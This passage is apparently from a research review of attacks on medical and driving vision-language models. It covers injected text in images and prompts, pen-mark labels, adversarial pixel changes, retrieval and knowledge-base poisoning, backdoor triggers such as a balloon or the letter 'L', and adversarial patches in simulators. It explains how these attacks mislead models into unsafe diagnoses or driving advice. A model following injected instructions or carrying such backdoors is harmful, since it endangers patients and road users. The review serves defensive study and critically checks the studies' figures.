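Zhang and colleagues conclude that the less visible text caused clinically relevant losses in all four models. The evidence is good for the equipment readout with o4-mini-high and Qwen 2.5-VL, but thin for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 93%, a difference of two wrong answers out of 30. Disguising the text may also matter less than it seems, because the researchers expect an attacker to target the connection between the endoscopy equipment and the model. If the attacker alters only the video sent to the model, the surgeon's screen stays clean and even a large box would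 go unnoticed.

The researchers chose these short clips because the right answer was clear, whereas real operations last hours. A box that appears for 15 seconds is visible for half of such a clip but only a tiny part of an operation. The harm it did in an operation would depend on how often the system queried the model and how much earlier video the model used.

### Labels that nobody meant as an attack

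Pathologists often write on glass slides, for instance to note how many lymph nodes contain cancer. In *A pen mark is all you need*, which first appeared in December 2024, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues asked whether such notes could mislead a model with no attacker involved.

Of 3,795 slides in a large public cancer archive, an average of 11.6% had pen marks, ranging from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. Five German pathology institutes then each checked at least 100 random cases from the previous five years. On average, 18.1% of their slides had marks, and two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text, so roughly one slide in eight had text for a model to read.

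The researchers used images of slides from 72 patients and made three versions of each, one without a label, one with a correct label and one with a false label. In 42 cases, the label was a handwritten note about how far a bowel tumour had grown, how many lymph nodes contained breast cancer, or which mutation a thyroid cancer had. In the other 30 cases, all prostate or ovarian cancers, the label was the logo of an invented cancer centre. An image of an ovarian tumour, for example, might carry the logo of a prostate cancer centre as its false label. Three models answered every question three times with each of two versions of the prompt, giving 3,888 answers.

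Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o got every answer wrong when given false handwritten notes. When the notes were correct, the two Claude models got every answer right and GPT-4o got 84% right. Without notes, average accuracy was 52% for tumour growth, 31% for lymph nodes and 64% for mutations.

| Model | Cancer type, no logo | Misleading logo | Logo that gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
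| Claude 3 Opus | 30% | 9% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 7% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 0% | 100% |

The models chose among five cancer types, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Without a logo, GPT-4o did no better than that. If a model can't identify the cancer from the tissue, the logo is the only useful information in the image, so it makes sense that GPT-4o's answers followed it. This explanation fits the mutation task less well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 93% of unlabelled thyroid slides, so it had other information to use, but it still followed every false note.

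The researchers added the notes to real patients' slides using the handwriting function in Microsoft Word, and placed them in the emptiest part of each image. False notes about tumour growth and lymph nodes were wrong by at least two steps. The researchers did not measure how often pathologists' own notes are wrong, and they accept that most are probably right, so a model that copies a note will usually give the correct answer. A hospital could therefore test such a model on marked slides and find it highly accurate without learning anything about its ability to read tissue. The model would also be useless as a second opinion, because it would repeat any mistake in the pathologist's note.

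### Asking the model to look again

All of these groups tried to make the models more careful, mostly with disappointing results. On the cancer images, Clusmann and colleagues added a reminder to follow the highest ethical standards. Successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 35 (64.8%) to 15 (27.8%) of 54, but the reminder did not protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The researchers also gave a second copy of the model the image and the first answer, and instructed it to search for malicious content. This did not protect those three models either, even when combined with the reminder.

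On the pathology slides, the researchers told the models to look only at the tissue and disregard labels. With false labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 2.8% to 6.5%, which could be chance, and GPT-4o's stayed at zero. With correct labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 91% to 100%, so the instruction didn't stop it from using them. The researchers suggest that the ethical reminder had worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the cancer images contained an obvious contradiction, whereas a label on a slide is normal.

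Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects in the surgical test. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. With the false box on screen, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 42% to 67%, but o4-mini-high's fell from 50% to 37%. The test used only ten clips, so the fall amounts to about four answers out of 30.

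The models' intermediate steps were often wrong too, especially on flow and amount. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the text disrupts how a model perceives the scene, before it reaches an answer. That is possible, but the written steps are weak evidence for it, since the text may have led a model to settle on "no bleeding" first and then produce steps to match. The pen-mark paper raises a similar concern, that a model can take its answer from a label and then explain it convincingly in terms of the tissue.

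Extra tools made the skin-cancer agent perform worse. Paul and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on cancers and the accuracy on other lesions, so guessing gives 50%. The figures combine results from two VLMs.

| System | Clean photographs | False text on the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 74% | 38% |
| Agent, lookup with the whole photograph | 77% | 27% |
| Agent, lookup with the cropped lesion | 77% | 25% |

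The tools raised accuracy by about three percentage points on clean photographs. Under attack, they lowered it by 11 to 14 points, because the false text also influenced the lookup, which then supplied the VLM with matching photographs that supported the wrong answer. The VLMs' stated confidence stayed high despite these errors, averaging 86% under attack with cropping.

A designer might hope to catch such errors by comparing the lookup's answer with the VLM's and raising an alarm if they differ. But there are only two possible answers, cancer or not, so if both are wrong they must agree. The largest share of faulty cases that this check can catch is:

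R = (p_lookup + p_VLM) / (p_lookup + p_VLM + p_both)

Here p_lookup is the share of cases in which only the lookup is wrong, p_VLM the share in which only the VLM is wrong, and p_both the share in which both are. With the whole photograph, both were wrong in 35% of all cases and R was 57%. With the cropped lesion, both were wrong in 55% of cases and R was 29%. In 309 photographs from Argentina, both were wrong in 31% of cases with the whole photograph and 49% with the cropped lesion. Checking one method against the other is therefore of limited use when both work from the same altered picture.

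### Consultations without images

These models were often poor at reading medical images, so they might resist false text better on tasks that suit them. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested chatbots on written consultations, where misread images could not explain failures. They simulated 216 conversations across 12 situations, such as a pregnant patient with nausea. In half of the conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. Some used details of the case to promote an unsuitable treatment, while others cited invented studies or guidelines.

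The attack counted as a success if the chatbot recommended the unsafe treatment in its next main answer. That happened in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended it every time, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 attacked conversations. The simulated patient then asked about safety, but the unsafe advice persisted two turns after the main answer in 69.4% of attacked conversations.

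The breakdown by severity is less reliable than the total. Five of the 12 situations are in the most dangerous group, so it should include 45 attacked conversations, but the paper reports 33 successes out of 36.

Chatbots that almost never made these mistakes on their own therefore made them nearly every time under attack. The 94.4% is not directly comparable with the 40 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on cancer images, because the models, tasks and definitions of success all differ. The surgical study allows a fairer comparison between attacks through the written prompt and attacks through the video, because Zhang and colleagues tested both on the same clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45% with false text in the prompt and 50% with the box on screen throughout, and the gap was just as small for the other models, so an attacker who can alter only the video would be at little disadvantage.

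### Specialised and newer models

The pathology study later appeared in *NEJM AI*. In *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden research centre behind much of this work, notes that the team tested only general commercial models and that models trained for pathology are presumably less easily misled. The study did not test this, and the skin-cancer results give it little support. False text shifted the two biomedical image encoders further towards the wrong diagnosis than it shifted the general one. LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM, gave the same wrong answer in at least four of five attempts on 48% of attacked photographs, compared with 40% for the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both models are small and freely available. LLaVA-Med was also worse at operating the tools, so medical training may not explain the difference.

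Newer models have since replaced all the commercial models used in the image and video tests. The cancer and pathology studies used models from 2024. Zhang and colleagues ran their tests in February 2026, but on versions from 2024 and 2025. Models have become better at reading images since then. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* describes Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, as the first mainstream model whose exam score rose significantly when it received the images. Miss rates of 17% to 41% on obvious cancers are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would miss without an attack.

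Better image reading may also make models somewhat more resistant to these attacks. In the surgical test, the box lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 52 percentage points and its successor's by 30. But o4-mini-high, also from 2025, lost 41 points, so a recent release date does not guarantee resistance.

For stronger models, the evidence comes from other kinds of attack or from very small samples. In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried a refined version of their text attack on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They tested only one scenario, in which the chatbot should refuse to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The attack worked in five of five attempts on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five out of five is compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. *When Background Matters* (2026) includes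 examples of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro giving altered clinical details under a different attack on medical inputs.

No test of false text in this section used a commercial model released in 2026. The pixel attack by Zhao and colleagues misled GPT-6 Astra, but it used no written instructions, so it doesn't show whether that model would follow an instruction written on a liver scan.

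## Tests of altered images and poisoned reference data in medical models

Text hidden in a scan has to be legible to the model, so a radiologist who enlarges the image may find it. An attacker can avoid this risk by slightly changing the pixels instead, or by leaving the scan alone and tampering with the model's training data or the reports it looks up. All of these attacks have worked on medical models in the laboratory, though the headline success rates often come from the settings that most favor the attacker.

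### Changes kept to the background

*When Background Matters* describes an attack that does not alter the part of the scan a doctor would examine, such as a tumour. A program that outlines structures in medical images marks this part, and the attack changes only large square areas outside it. The changes move the image's vectors towards those of a target picture, a white page with a false diagnosis written on it. They also shift the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of an image, from the tumour to the background.

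Software labeled parts of each image as background, but what counts as background depends on the diagnosis being considered. A collarbone at the edge of a chest X-ray is irrelevant to pneumonia but matters when checking for a fracture. The paper notes that the attack may work less well on pathology slides, where tissue fills most of the image.

The researchers used 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, mammograms and skin photographs. They computed the changes using four versions of CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, and tested the altered images on six VLMs. An OpenAI model compared each VLM's answer about the original image with its answer about the altered one and scored the difference from 0 to 1. A plausible change to an important detail, such as "mild" becoming "severe", scored high, while an answer about the wrong type of scan scored close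 to zero.

| Model | Lowest average score for an image type | Highest average score for an image type |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | 0.73 (X-ray, CT) | 0.87 (mammogram) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.71 (X-ray, CT) | 0.83 (MRI) |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.29 (mammogram) | 0.93 (MRI) |
| GPT-5 | 0.46 (X-ray) | 0.51 (skin) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 (X-ray) | 0.52 (ultrasound) |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.35 (ultrasound) | 0.44 (MRI) |

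The table leaves out the ultrasound scores for GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision, which the paper labels "predicted", so they may not be measurements.

These scores are not success rates. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers became dangerously wrong and the rest stayed the same, or that every answer changed in some ambiguous way. Ordinary variation between answers may also raise the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.48 in one test and 0.33 when the researchers allowed only a quarter as much change to the scan. Without a score comparing two answers to the same unaltered scan, it is hard to know how much of that 0.33 the attack caused.

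The comparison with older attacks is also questionable. The paper's text reports a combined score for effect and image quality of 0.408 on GPT-5 and describes this as nearly double the best older attack's 0.225, but the results table lists one older attack at 0.33.

The researchers judged image quality in two ways. A medical image encoder gave the original and altered images an average cosine similarity of 0.85 out of 1. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, also rated 30 altered images of each type on a five-point scale, where 3 meant the changes were noticeable but the image was still interpretable, and 5 meant the image was indistinguishable from the original. The paper's altered images averaged 3.5, compared with 3.1 for M-Attack. The paper calls its changes imperceptible, which is too strong for a score of 3.5, although a radiologist who never sees the original might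 not notice them.

### Making a system fetch the wrong reports

Some medical systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers each question with the help of documents or images fetched from a database. An image encoder converts the patient's X-ray into a vector. A retriever fetches the stored reports whose vectors are closest to it, and a VLM then writes its answer using the X-ray and those reports.

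A small example shows how an attacker can exploit the comparison. Suppose every vector has two values and a length of 1. The similarity of two vectors is then the product of their first values plus the product of their second values. The X-ray's vector is (0.80, 0.60), the right report's is (0.60, 0.80) and a wrong report's is (1, 0):

right report: 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.96

wrong report: 0.80 × 1 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.80

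The system fetches the right report. Now the attacker changes the pixels so that the X-ray's vector becomes (0.98, 0.20):

right report: 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.80 ≈ 0.75

wrong report: 0.98 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.98

The system now fetches the wrong report, although nobody has changed the database. The two reports match the X-ray equally well when its vector lies halfway between theirs, so turning it just over 10 degrees is enough to reverse their ranking. Real vectors have hundreds of values. Most systems also fetch several reports, so a single wrong one may not change the answer.

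*Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on 100 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of hospital X-rays and reports. The system had called all 100 normal before the attack. The aim was to make it report pneumonia or, in a separate task, oedema (fluid in the lungs). For each task, the database held 1,000 reports of the disease and 1,000 normal reports, and the system fetched five reports per X-ray. The researchers tried three medical retrievers with two answering models, LLaVA and its medical version, LLaVA-Med.

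An attack counted as successful if the language model DeepSeek classified the finished report as describing the disease. On a sample of 500 reports, DeepSeek's labels matched those of medically trained annotators 96.6% of the time. The table shows the success rates for pneumonia with LLaVA-Med.

| Largest change per pixel, out of 255 brightness levels | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
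| 2 | 98% | 14% | 48% | 53% |
| 8 | 98% | 63% | 66% | 76% |
| 32 | 99% | 87% | 93% | 93% |

Across both tasks and both answering models, success rates ranged from 11% to 99%. Shang and colleagues claim an average above 90% "under appropriate parameter configuration", but the average over the three retrievers exceeds 90% only for pneumonia with LLaVA-Med at the largest image change, 32 brightness levels. At that setting, the average is 82% for pneumonia with LLaVA and 83% for oedema with either model. A change of 32 levels is an eighth of the full brightness range and would probably be visible on a grey X-ray.

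PMC-CLIP was so easy to mislead that, with LLaVA-Med, two older attacks also succeeded at least 95% of the time using the smallest change. On BiomedCLIP, one of these attacks succeeded between 26% and 31% of the time, regardless of the size of the change. Perhaps about a quarter of the X-rays were so close to the borderline that almost any change would produce a false alarm. A test with random noise could have shown whether this was the case.

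The attack only made healthy patients appear ill. It doesn't show that someone could hide real pneumonia in the same way, which would usually be worse for the patient.

Retrieval made the system more accurate when nobody attacked it. With BiomedCLIP, LLaVA-Med's accuracy on pneumonia rose from 72.1% to 81.9%. The lookup in Paul and colleagues' skin-cancer agent involved the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability to attack.

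### False cases in the reference database

An attacker who can add to the database doesn't need to alter any patient's scan, but he doesn't know which scans the system will receive. Chest X-rays look very similar, however, so their vectors form dense clusters. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploited this by altering a few images so that each one's vector moved towards the centre of a cluster, where it would match many future patients' scans. They then rewrote the reports attached to these images. Because models tend to correct obvious errors, they kept the new reports within the range of reasonable clinical doubt, for example by making a finding sound less urgent.

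The poisoned cases made up less than 1% of each database. Across five datasets of X-rays and tissue images, performance fell by 8.78% on average, but the effect was larger for patients whose scans matched a poisoned case. The table shows accuracy on yes-or-no questions about MIMIC-CXR images, converted from the paper's scale, on which guessing counts as zero. The poisoned column shows the average for two retrievers.

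| Answering model | No retrieval | Clean database | Poisoned database, all questions | Questions that fetched a poisoned case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 69% | 67% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 87% | 83% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 61% | 70% | 66% | 61% |
| Claude 4.5 | 50% | 71% | 63% | 50% |

All four models were more accurate on average with the poisoned database than with no database. But on questions that fetched a poisoned case, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did worse than they would have without retrieval, so a hospital that checked only average accuracy would miss the harm.

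The last column may exaggerate the damage, because those questions could have been harder to begin with. Yang and colleagues also average the clean results over retrievers, which makes small differences hard to interpret. On another set of X-rays, Gemini 2.5 did better with one retriever and a poisoned database than it did on average with a clean database.

When the researchers raised the poisoned share to 8%, the system fetched a poisoned case for nearly every question. Filters that removed unusual images, unusual reports or badly matched pairs barely changed how often this happened. All the tests used flat images, so they don't cover full CT or MRI exams.

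### Tampered training data

A hospital that finds a false case in a database can delete it, but a backdoor stays in the trained model or in whatever the developer added to it.

*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in four medical models that label an image by finding the closest written description, and do not write reports. A hospital with few labelled images can adapt such a model by prompt learning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a short series of vectors to put in front of each disease name. The attacker trains these vectors together with a faint pattern, so that any image carrying the pattern gets the label he has chosen. Khan and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training examples in their tests. They cite a success rate above 90% for BAPLe, the earlier version of the attack, with accuracy on clean images preserved.

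They then tested whether the backdoor would still work if a hospital used the poisoned vectors with a different model. Across six collections of chest X-rays and tissue images, it sometimes did, depending on the images and the original model.

The 5% figure applies to an attacker who runs the training himself, either as a company that adapts models for hospitals or as someone who shares finished vectors online. An outsider who can only slip images into somebody else's training data has much less control and might need a different share.

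Tests on general-purpose VLMs give a rough idea of how much training data an attacker would need to poison. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), none of the three kinds of trigger tested on LLaVA-7B worked when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that did poorly at 1% worked reliably at about 5%. If these shares held for medical images, which neither paper tested, 10 altered scans in a training set of 10,000 would not be enough, but 500 probably would.

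*BadToken* (2025) describes a backdoor in a model that writes about X-rays. The trigger was the letter "L" that commonly marks the patient's left side, and it made the model add harmful treatment advice to an otherwise normal description. The researchers used 2,000 chest X-rays to build the attack data and 50 to test it. One of the 50 clean images also produced the harmful advice. Because the trigger is so common, nobody has to tamper with a scan after training, but the advice would appear in so many reports that staff would probably notice it quickly.

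### Getting an altered image through a hospital

The experiments on altered scans start with a finished image file and send it almost directly to the model. In a hospital, a scan may pass through the scanner's export software, an archive and an outside company's system, each of which can resize or compress it or change its brightness scale. The two papers tested some of these steps separately in software. Neither tested a model with certified robustness, a guarantee that randomised smoothing can give.

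| Processing before the model received the image | Medusa's success with LLaVA-Med | Medusa's success with LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 52% | 51% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 55% | 51% |
| Compression by a neural network | 57% | 44% |
| Noise removal by an image generator | 43% | 39% |

Shang and colleagues don't state which retriever or size of change these figures refer to, so the exact loss is unclear. Added noise or neural-network compression also weakened the background attack, whose score fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision. Khan and colleagues found that blurring and ordinary JPEG compression helped against backdoors in only some combinations of model and dataset. Routine processing would stop many attacks but not all, and an attacker who alters the file just before it reaches the model avoids most of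 that processing.

Shang and colleagues assume the attacker knows that the system's retriever is a medical image-text model, but not which one. Their results suggest that the choice of retriever matters a great deal, since the same small change succeeded 98% of the time with one retriever and 14% with another. It is unclear how unfamiliar the target retriever was, because the paper lists separate models for computing the changes but also describes a procedure in which two of three models stand in for the third.

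Yang and colleagues call one version of their attack black-box, but it still needs many similarity scores from the retriever's image encoder and a sample of the database. They argue that an attacker could collect this sample by querying the system.

As with hidden text, someone who can alter the file could often do damage more simply by deleting or swapping the scan. *When Background Matters* argues that its attack is stealthier, because the lesion stays in place and a clinician has less reason to suspect the image. This stealth helps an attacker only if the clinician relies on the draft.

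Shang and colleagues propose a more specific motive, in which a patient fabricates evidence of a misdiagnosis to claim money from a hospital or insurer. The patient needs an X-ray that looks healthy to a human expert and a report of pneumonia, and the attack produces both. A swapped scan would be useless for this purpose. The patient may also be able to submit the image directly, without breaking into anything. The scheme still fails if a radiologist corrects the draft report or if investigators compare the file with the scanner's original.

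Poisoning a database can be even easier if it accepts contributions from outsiders. Shang and colleagues note that medical reference collections often include crowd-sourced material, and their own test database drew partly on Wikipedia.

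## Tests of patches and altered images on driving models

Tests of patches and altered images on driving models vary in realism. Tests on recorded images show whether an attack changes a model's answer, and simulators add movement. In a closed-loop test, the model also controls the simulated car, so each decision changes what it sees next and a mistake can end in a crash. Tests with printed or painted objects add the effects of ink, daylight and a real camera lens. The main tests of patches on driving vision-language models used pictures and simulators, and they measured the models' advice rather than collisions.

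### Altered recordings

Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, altered dashboard videos to make VLMs describe them differently. They first changed pixels on objects such as cars and pedestrians, one frame at a time. They then changed the areas where objects moved, to make the model's vectors for neighbouring frames less alike. This breaks the video's continuity, so a model might wrongly conclude, for example, that a pedestrian crossed after the car had stopped.

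The researchers computed the changes on public models and tested them on two general VLMs and on Dolphins, a VLM trained for driving. The table gives success rates on 800 videos from the public BDD100K dataset.

| Attack | Video-LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Dolphins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 25% | 35% | 18% |
| Projected gradient descent | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| Changes to separate frames | 33% | 45% | 47% |
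| The same, plus changes between frames | 71% | 84% | 46% |

An attack counted as a success if the model's descriptions before and after it had a word overlap below 0.5. Overlap is the number of words found in both descriptions divided by the number of distinct words across the two. This is a poor measure of danger. "The car should stop" and "The car should not stop" share four of five words, an overlap of 0.8, so an attack that caused this reversal would count as a failure. "Slow down" and "reduce speed" share no words, so a harmless rewording would count as a success.

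The benefit of attacking movement is also uncertain, because some of the gain could come from changing the pixels more. The second stage adds changes to those made in the first, and it reduced the altered frames' similarity to the originals from 0.93 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. The attack also requires access to the video between the camera and the model.

### A camouflaged car

Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, designed an attack that could in principle be carried out on a real road. They computed a texture to cover a whole car, rendered images of the car in the driving simulator CARLA, and tested Dolphins on them. The texture pushes the vectors from the image encoder and the connecting layer away from those of an ordinary car. Because the attack doesn't target a particular output sentence, the attacker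 doesn't need to know what question the driving system will ask.

The researchers measured success separately for planning, prediction and perception, and compared their texture with a random one and with older attacks designed for other vision models.

| Pattern | Planning | Prediction | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random texture | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DGA (patch) | 28% | 20% | 10% |
| DAS (camouflage) | 36% | 16% | 5% |
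| FCA (camouflage) | 26% | 24% | 4% |
| RAUCA (camouflage) | 14% | 40% | 18% |
| Universal Camouflage Attack | 78% | 56% | 28% |

The random texture serves as a control, showing that an odd-looking car alone did not cause these failures, although it did change the wording of the answers. GPT-4 compared each answer with the original and scored it out of 10. The average was 8.2 for the random texture, 7.1 for the best older attack and 4.3 for the new attack.

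Kong and colleagues used camera positions that suit a drone better than a car. They placed the camera 5 or 10 metres away and pointed it down at 22.5, 45 or 67.5 degrees. If the distance runs from the camera to the car, even the shallowest angle puts the camera 1.9 metres above its target at 5 metres and 3.8 metres above it at 10. A dashboard camera looks almost straight ahead, and the attack weakened as the angle became shallower. It also weakened with distance, from 78% at 5 metres to 56% at 10. Kong and colleagues did not paint a real car, and they acknowledge that the attack works mainly in white-box settings.

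### Posters beside a simulated road

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial patches on three camera-only systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, while a car drove through the CARLA simulator. LeapVAD first lists the critical objects in a scene, then chooses between a fast decision process and a slower one that reasons at more length.

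In one scenario, the car approached a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian was on it. The patch covered one square metre of a bus shelter and became visible at about 30 metres. In the other, the car travelled at 85 km/h with a concrete barrier on its right. The patch covered two square metres of a billboard and became visible at about 80 metres. Each patch took about 6,000 black-box queries to compute.

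The researchers sampled a frame every half second and counted how often the model recommended accelerating at the crossing or turning right towards the barrier.

| Model | Unsafe advice at the crossing | Unsafe advice on the highway | Unsafe advice without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 3.8% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 6.3% |

The patches also changed what the models described. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of frames without a patch and 21.2% with one. OmniDrive fell from 89.7% to 34.8% and LeapVAD from 94.6% to 48.2%. LeapVAD recommended accelerating in 68.4% of frames with a patch, so in at least 16.6% it must have mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended accelerating. On the highway, the same calculation gives at least 33.8% of frames in which it mentioned the barrier and still recommended turning towards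 it. However, the researchers searched for keywords such as "pedestrian" and "crossing", so a sentence saying that no pedestrian was present may have counted as a mention.

The paper calls these tests closed-loop but reports no collisions, near misses or stopping distances, and it is unclear whether the models' advice ever changed the car's path. The patch search also appears to have queried only Dolphins, so the patches may have been less effective against the other two systems than patches developed on those systems would be.

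### When the patch meets a different model

Fernandez and colleagues measured this loss directly in the companion study. They made a separate patch for each system and tested each one on all three, with five simulated approaches per combination. These are the results at the crossing.

| Patch made for | Success on Dolphins | Success on OmniDrive | Success on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
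| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Patches' success rates fell by an average of 12.7 percentage points at the crossing and 11.9 on the highway when they were used on a system they weren't computed for. The paper's text gives a loss of 14.6 points, which doesn't match its tables. A single patch computed for all three systems succeeded on 63.5% to 69.8% of frames, so an attacker who doesn't know which system a car uses would still succeed on most frames in this simulation.

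The paper attributes transfer mainly to shared image encoders, because Dolphins and LeapVAD use related ones and OmniDrive uses a different type. The evidence for this is weak. The patch made for LeapVAD worked slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD, so its transfer rate is 1.01 by the paper's formula. The paper lists it as 0.85, apparently because it divided by the success rate of the patch made for OmniDrive. With the correct figure, OmniDrive no longer looks resistant to the LeapVAD patch, although patches made for Dolphins did transfer to it least well.

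### Why a patch has to keep working

Driving software can discard one strange answer if the next few frames contradict it. If it follows the majority of five answers and their errors are independent, a 30% error rate falls to 16%, but a 73% error rate, as with Dolphins at the crossing, rises to 87%. Real errors also come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike, so voting helps less even when the error rate is low.

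In the patch comparison, the longest run of unsafe answers averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, depending on the system and scenario. With frames half a second apart, that is about three seconds or more, and a car at 30 km/h travels 25 metres in three seconds. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring the same answer across three to five frames would not stop the attack.

At a steady 85 km/h, the car would cover the 80 metres to the billboard in 3.4 seconds, enough time for seven frames, but the paper reports 8 to 12 frames per trial. The car may have slowed down, or the patch may have been visible from further away.

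*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a much longer attack, in which another vehicle tries to divert a self-driving car from its route. The attacking vehicle has to drive realistically while influencing the car through many rounds of seeing, planning and steering.

### A balloon as the trigger

In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) used everyday objects as triggers instead of a computed pattern. They planted a backdoor in two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, so that a traffic cone, balloon, football, rose or fire hydrant would make the model recommend sudden braking or acceleration. Here the attacker supplies the model to the carmaker and controls its training.

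The researchers took 3,000 road pictures from nuScenes, another public collection, and used an image editor to add the trigger object. They used a language model to rewrite the matching answers to recommend the dangerous action, then trained the VLMs on these 3,000 tampered examples and 3,000 clean ones. Without the clean examples, the models recommended the dangerous action for at least 96% of ordinary pictures, which any buyer would have noticed.

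The backdoor worked on 57% to 90% of edited pictures, depending on the model, object and action. It triggered the same advice on at most 3.7% of ordinary pictures. LLaVA-1.5's scores on two standard tests of image understanding fell by less than half a point, so those tests would not have exposed the tampering.

Edited pictures can contain traces of the editing software, which a model might learn to recognise instead of the object. Ni and colleagues therefore also used photographs of real objects. When shown 100 photographs of people holding red balloons, the backdoored LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time. The results for the cone and the football are less reliable, because the researchers had only 25 photographs of each and some of the reported rates, such as 65%, are impossible with 25 photographs.

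This is the only VLM attack so far to use real objects, but the model was tested on separate photographs and no car moved. When the trigger was a football, further training on 3,000 clean pictures reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Ni and colleagues consider such retraining impractical for companies that rely on outside suppliers, though a carmaker that already adapts its models to local roads might remove the backdoor without knowing it was there.

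### Cars without a language model

Vision systems without a language model have similar problems, and researchers have tested some of these attacks on real vehicles. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on stereo cameras, which estimate distance from the small shift between two images:

distance = f × B / d

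Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe to its neighbour and find a shift of 40 or 20 pixels instead. The object then appears to be 7.5 or 15 metres away.

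The Florida team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A self-driving system interpreted part of the vehicle as closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, noted that fences and other regular patterns can cause the same error without an attacker.

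According to the university's announcement, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but the announcement gives no success rates. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that plain repetition inside a small patch had almost no effect. The software estimated 7.1 metres for a patch 7 metres away. The design and position of the pattern probably matter a great deal. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a test in which a ground robot drove towards two patches, from 10 metres away to 2 metres, but the robot had no depth sensor to measure the true distance.

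*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews a printed patch on a car's bonnet that hid the car from an object detector, and road markings made to look like dirt that caused a lane-keeping system to steer left. In another study, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80. Other attacks use reflective patches that work only in headlights, or lights whose flicker is invisible to people but adds stripes to a camera image.

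*AD²* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect on driving because it scores how well agents drive in the CARLA simulator, rather than what a model writes. In the worst case, attacks cut the driving scores of Transfuser and Interfuser, two driving agents without a language model, by 99%.

### Whether the language part adds risk

The component analysis in the transfer study by Fernandez and colleagues attributes 77% to 82% of the vulnerability to the image encoder, and the rest to the language model and the parts that connect the two. Together with the results on conventional systems, this suggests that most patch attacks exploit a weakness that cars had before they used language models.

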